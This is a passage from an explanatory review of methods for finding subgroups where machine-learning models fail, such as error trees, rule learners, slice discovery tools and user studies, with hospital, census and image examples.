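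A surrogate might never split on dialysis. Suppose the classifier labels the 3,000 patients with more than one earlier admission high-risk and everyone else, including all the dialysis patients, low-risk. Splitting on earlier admissions lowers the impurity of the labels from 0.42 to zero, while splitting on dialysis would lower it by only 0.006. The surrogate therefore stops at two leaves with perfect fidelity.

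Adding error rates to those leaves would not reveal the fault either. If 400 of the errors fall in the high-risk leaf and 840 in the low-risk leaf, their error rates are 13% and 12%, too close for either leaf to stand out.

An error tree can also make a simple fault look complicated. Nushi (2021), in *Responsible Machine Learning with Error Analysis*, used Microsoft's tool on a model that predicts from census records whether people earn more than $50,000. The model was wrong about 23.65% of people overall, but about 96.77% of married people with capital gains above 4,401 and more than 12 years of education. Roughly 24% of people in these records earn more than $50,000, so a model that predicted low income for almost everyone would have a similar overall error rate and would fail on this kind of group. Nushi's model combined only three trees, so it plausibly did this. If so, a surrogate would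 have shown the problem more directly, because nearly all its leaves would have had the same label.

For models that return a number, Smith, Holder and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting algorithmic bias in medical-AI models using conformal trees*, use the residual $\varepsilon_i$, the recorded outcome minus the prediction. They look for the region $S$ with the largest average residual, ignoring its sign:

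$$\max_S\;\frac{1}{n(S)}\sum_{x_i\in S}|\varepsilon_i|.$$

Here $n(S)$ is the number of cases in the region. Without further limits, the best region would contain only the worst prediction, because adding any other case could not raise the average. Smith and colleagues approximate the search with a regression tree, which can have a maximum depth and a minimum number of cases per split, and calculate an interval for each node. They tested the method on synthetic data and on a sepsis model with records from a hospital in Atlanta.

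### Rules that predict errors

A set of rules can describe some errors precisely and leave the rest unexplained, whereas a tree has to assign every case to a leaf. In *Towards Automated Error Analysis*, Gao, Singh and Mooney (2022) learned rules for the errors of two question-answering models. The rules used words from the questions and correct answers, broader categories for those words, and objects automatically detected in the pictures. They kept a rule only if at least 60% of the cases it covered were errors, and if it met the same threshold on a tenth of the data held out from the rule learner.

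For a model that answers questions about pictures, 404 rules covered 14.1% of the errors. For a model that answers common-sense questions, 81 rules covered 60.8%. In a comparison of methods, decision trees had lower precision.

The rules for the picture model suggested that it could not read text in pictures. It was wrong on 82.7% of "what" questions that mentioned a letter, and other rules covered street signs and websites. When the researchers sent questions covered by these rules to a second model that could read text, overall accuracy rose from 69.64% to 69.82%. The gain was small partly because the rules covered only about 4% of questions.

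Some rules depend on the correct answer. For example, the common-sense model was always wrong when the correct answer contained "kitchen". Such a rule describes past errors, but people can't use it to predict an error on a new question unless they already know the answer.

### Subgroups that overlap

An error tree divides cases into groups that do not overlap. In the hospital example, a dialysis patient over 80 who lives alone belongs to both problem groups, but the tree counts this patient only under dialysis. The first split also makes it hard to find a group defined by a single other feature.

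Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, avoid this problem in a program called Slice Finder. Researchers in this field call a subgroup a slice and the search for badly served ones slice discovery. Slice Finder tests every group defined by one feature value, then groups defined by two, and so on, but it does not subdivide a group that it has already reported. It prefers short descriptions first, then larger groups, then larger effects. For a group $S$ and the remaining cases $S'$, the effect size is

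$$\phi=\sqrt2\;\frac{\psi(S)-\psi(S')}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2+\sigma_{S'}^2}},$$

where $\psi$ is the model's average loss and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the losses. With a loss of 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, dialysis has an effect size of about 2.0 and being over 70 about 0.25. At a threshold of 0.4, which Chung and colleagues used in some of their tests, the program would report dialysis but not age.

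To test the program, Chung and colleagues flipped half the labels in randomly chosen subgroups of synthetic data. The exhaustive search recovered these subgroups more accurately than an error tree, and both did much better than clustering similar cases. But the exhaustive search takes more computing time.

Another program, SliceLine, scores each group by balancing its size against its errors. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) explains that SliceLine saves time by skipping all subdivisions of a group that fails a condition such as the minimum size, because they must fail too.

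How a search weighs a group's size against its error rate affects which faults an analyst sees first. *FreaAI* (2021) gives an example from census data, where a model classified 68.8% of a group of 122 people correctly and 79.7% of a group of 8,538. The larger group had the lower p-value, so it was stronger evidence of a fault. A hospital might still care more about a small group that its classifier gets almost entirely wrong.

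### Chance findings

Searching many subgroups creates false alarms. If a model is equally accurate everywhere, eight independent tests at the 5% level will flag at least one subgroup 34% of the time. Slice Finder limits false alarms with α-investing, in which each test that flags no subgroup uses up part of an error budget and each test that flags one adds to it. This keeps the expected number of false findings below a chosen fraction of the expected number of all findings.

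Even with such safeguards, a search can return too many subgroups to read. In *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) examined a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. Slice Finder tested 34,716 possible subgroups in data covering 60,998 hospital stays and 91 features, and reported 748 of them.

Subbaswamy and colleagues' own program, AFISP, first finds the part of the data where the model does worst, here about 10%. It then learns rules that describe the patients in that part and tests each rule, correcting for multiple tests. AFISP returned 13 subgroups, all of which Slice Finder had also found. Eight of the 13 involved nonspecific lung disease or acute respiratory failure, so even this short list was repetitive. When the researchers planted one faulty subgroup in simulated data, Slice Finder found it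 in 94.6% of runs and AFISP in 83.4%, but the difference was not significant with 50 runs.

The choice of performance measure can also cause false alarms. The deterioration model had an AUC of 0.986 overall but 0.91 for patients with sepsis. If most sepsis patients have similar risks, they are harder to rank, so even perfectly correct probabilities would give a lower AUC.

The mix of patients can also make a model look better. Ladhania, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied a model of persistent opioid use after surgery in *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*. Its AUC was 0.93 for Black patients and 0.86 for White patients. When they matched White patients to similar Black patients, the AUC for White patients rose to 0.88 or 0.89, and the difference was no longer significant. A search for low AUCs would not have flagged Black patients,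 although earlier research had found that they were less likely to receive optimal treatment.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose a check called JANUS. It takes a list of yes-or-no properties and compares the model's error rates with and without each one. It then shuffles the yes and no labels to create decoys, which show how large a difference can arise by chance. With $L$ real properties and $K$ decoys, the estimated share of false findings above a threshold $\tau$ is

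$$\frac{(L/K)\,D(\tau)}{\max(1,R(\tau))},$$

where $R(\tau)$ and $D(\tau)$ are the numbers of real properties and decoys whose differences reach the threshold. If five of 40 real properties and four of 200 decoys reach it, chance alone would account for about 0.8 of the five, or 16%. JANUS allows at most 10%, so it would need a different threshold. It then rechecks the selected properties on separate data.

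Repantis and colleagues tested JANUS on answers from the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. On 160 questions about linked tables, JANUS confirmed that the model made more errors when a question needed more lookups (65% against 7.5%). On samples from two public benchmarks, SliceLine found groups with high error rates, but JANUS confirmed no patterns.

That negative result is weak evidence, because in simulations with samples of this size, JANUS confirmed a real difference of 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. A difference had to be between 36 and 47 points for JANUS to have an 80% chance of confirming it. JANUS also raised more false alarms than a standard correction for multiple tests. In simulations based on one benchmark, with no real patterns, it confirmed at least one pattern in 8.5% of audits, compared with 1.4% for the standard correction.

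### Searching images

Photographs have no columns for age or dialysis, so a search needs another way to define groups. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020) grows error trees on numerical features taken from inside a neural network. One leaf, where feature 1634 was below 1.3779, had an error rate of 31.8% and contained 46% of the failures. Someone still has to look at images to work out what feature 1634 represents.

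Other methods group similar images without naming a feature. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, give each image $i$ a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and maximise

$$\sum_i w_i l_i+\lambda\sum_i\sum_j w_iw_jq_{ij}.$$

The first term favours images with a high loss $l_i$. The second favours images that resemble each other, because $q_{ij}$ is 1 if image $j$ is among the nearest neighbours of image $i$ and 0 otherwise. A limit on the total weight keeps the group small. On a benchmark with known faulty groups, 47% to 61% of the ten highest-ranked images belonged to the right group, depending on the type of fault. For an earlier method, Domino, the range was 36% to 53%.

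*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer comparison. In the table, the first figure is the percentage of a discovered group's ten most typical images that belong to the known faulty group. The second is the same percentage for all the images in the discovered group.

| Dataset | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 53 / 5 | 34 / 15 | 25 / 25 | 83 / 76 |
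| CelebA (faces) | 61 / 49 | 55 / 20 | 60 / 58 | 84 / 66 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 75 / 58 | 64 / 26 | 40 / 34 | 91 / 86 |
| MNIST-Sum (digits) | 44 / 14 | 33 / 23 | 55 / 55 | 100 / 95 |

The first three methods analysed ordinary neural networks, but CB-SLICE needs one that first predicts readable concepts, such as "blonde hair", and derives its label from them. It therefore cannot work on a black box. Judging a method by the ten most typical images in a set it finds can make it look better than it is. On Waterbirds, about half of Domino's top ten came from the right group, but only 5% of the whole set did.

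Benchmarks like these score methods on whether they find groups that researchers already know. *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that most of them use simplified misleading cues, such as the background behind a bird. Even with these cues, the known group may describe the model's fault poorly. Konforti and colleagues found that their model correctly labelled about 80% of land birds on water, and that its errors also depended on misjudging the birds' size.

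### Whether people draw the right conclusions

Finding a group of errors is useful only if people can tell what the images have in common and whether the model does badly on such images. Many evaluations don't test this. *HiBug2* (2025), for example, asked four practitioners which of two methods they preferred.

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, did check people's conclusions. They trained a network to detect objects in everyday photographs and planted no faults in it. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups of up to 20 images. Each group came from Domino, from a similar method called PlaneSpot, or from a random selection of the network's errors. For each group, the students described where they thought the network did badly.

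Johnson and colleagues then collected new images that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object. They found enough matching images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
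| Domino | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The random errors are a fair approximation of what an analyst would see by looking through a model's mistakes, so this is direct evidence that an error search can help people. But more than a quarter of the descriptions based on Domino were wrong.

Descriptions were no more reliable when the group seemed easy to describe. Those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on the two methods. A search can produce a convincing group by picking out the errors from a category that the model usually handles well. Suppose a model recognises stop signs in 900 of 1,000 snowy photographs. If the search shows an analyst 20 of the 100 failures, the analyst will probably blame the snow, even if the model fails just as often in sunshine.

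People also interpreted the same images differently. Three students saw each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. In an error tree, the path to each leaf defines the group, so readers don't have to guess what its members have in common, but they could still be wrong about why the model fails on them.

### Faults that an error search cannot find

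An error search treats every disagreement with the recorded outcome as the model's mistake, but some of the rules that Gao and colleagues learned exposed a fault in the scoring instead. In one case, the picture model's answer to a question about where boys in soccer uniforms were was "field", which was marked wrong because the expected answer was "soccer field". An analyst can often spot such problems by reading a few cases from each leaf.

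Outcomes with the same errors as the training data are more dangerous, because they produce no disagreement to investigate. In Liu and Yang's simulation of unrecorded deaths among older women farmers, held-back records with the same omission would have agreed with the network's low predictions. That subgroup would then have shown no excess errors for an error tree to split on.

Error trees miss confounded patterns for a similar reason. In the earlier invented example, a model that labels all pneumonia patients with asthma as likely survivors is correct for 94% of them. If it is correct for 90% of other patients, an error tree would make the model look especially reliable for patients with asthma. The diabetes pattern that Bastani and colleagues found with a surrogate could also have improved accuracy on the records, so an error tree might have missed it.

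The search can also only find groups that appear in the test data. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that if the data contain few or no patients with HIV, the search cannot reveal that a model fails on them. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021) suggests collecting reports from people who notice failures, which can reveal problems missing from the test set.

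### What a direct comparison would require

No published experiment appears to compare a surrogate, an error search and unaided inspection on the same black box. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) does measure whether people can find a model's errors. Participants work with a flawed model of bicycle rentals, then choose which of six ranges of feature values contains a substantial error. But the study compares ways of helping people with explanations, and a guess would be right one time in six.

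Researchers could compare these approaches directly by giving every analyst the same black box, the same held-back records with outcomes, and an hour to query the model and tabulate its results. One group would get only these. The second would also get a surrogate tree, the third the same tree with the black box's error rate at each leaf, and the fourth an error tree of equal size. Comparing the second and third groups would separate the benefit of the surrogate from the benefit of seeing the outcomes.

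The experimenters would plant both kinds of fault. They could create systematic errors by altering the training labels for a subgroup while leaving the held-out outcomes correct. They would need simulated patients to create a confounded pattern, because they must know what would have happened without treatment. Some models should have no planted fault, and the analysts should not know how many faults to expect. The analysts would also need medical knowledge.

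As in Johnson and colleagues' study, the experimenters should test every reported subgroup on new cases and count false alarms as well as faults found. They should score the two kinds of fault separately, because an average could hide that a tool is good at finding one kind and useless for the other.

Such a study would need more participants than most studies so far. If one tool helped 65% of analysts find a particular fault and another helped 50%, an experiment would need about 170 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Having each analyst examine several models, with a different tool each time, would reduce that number.
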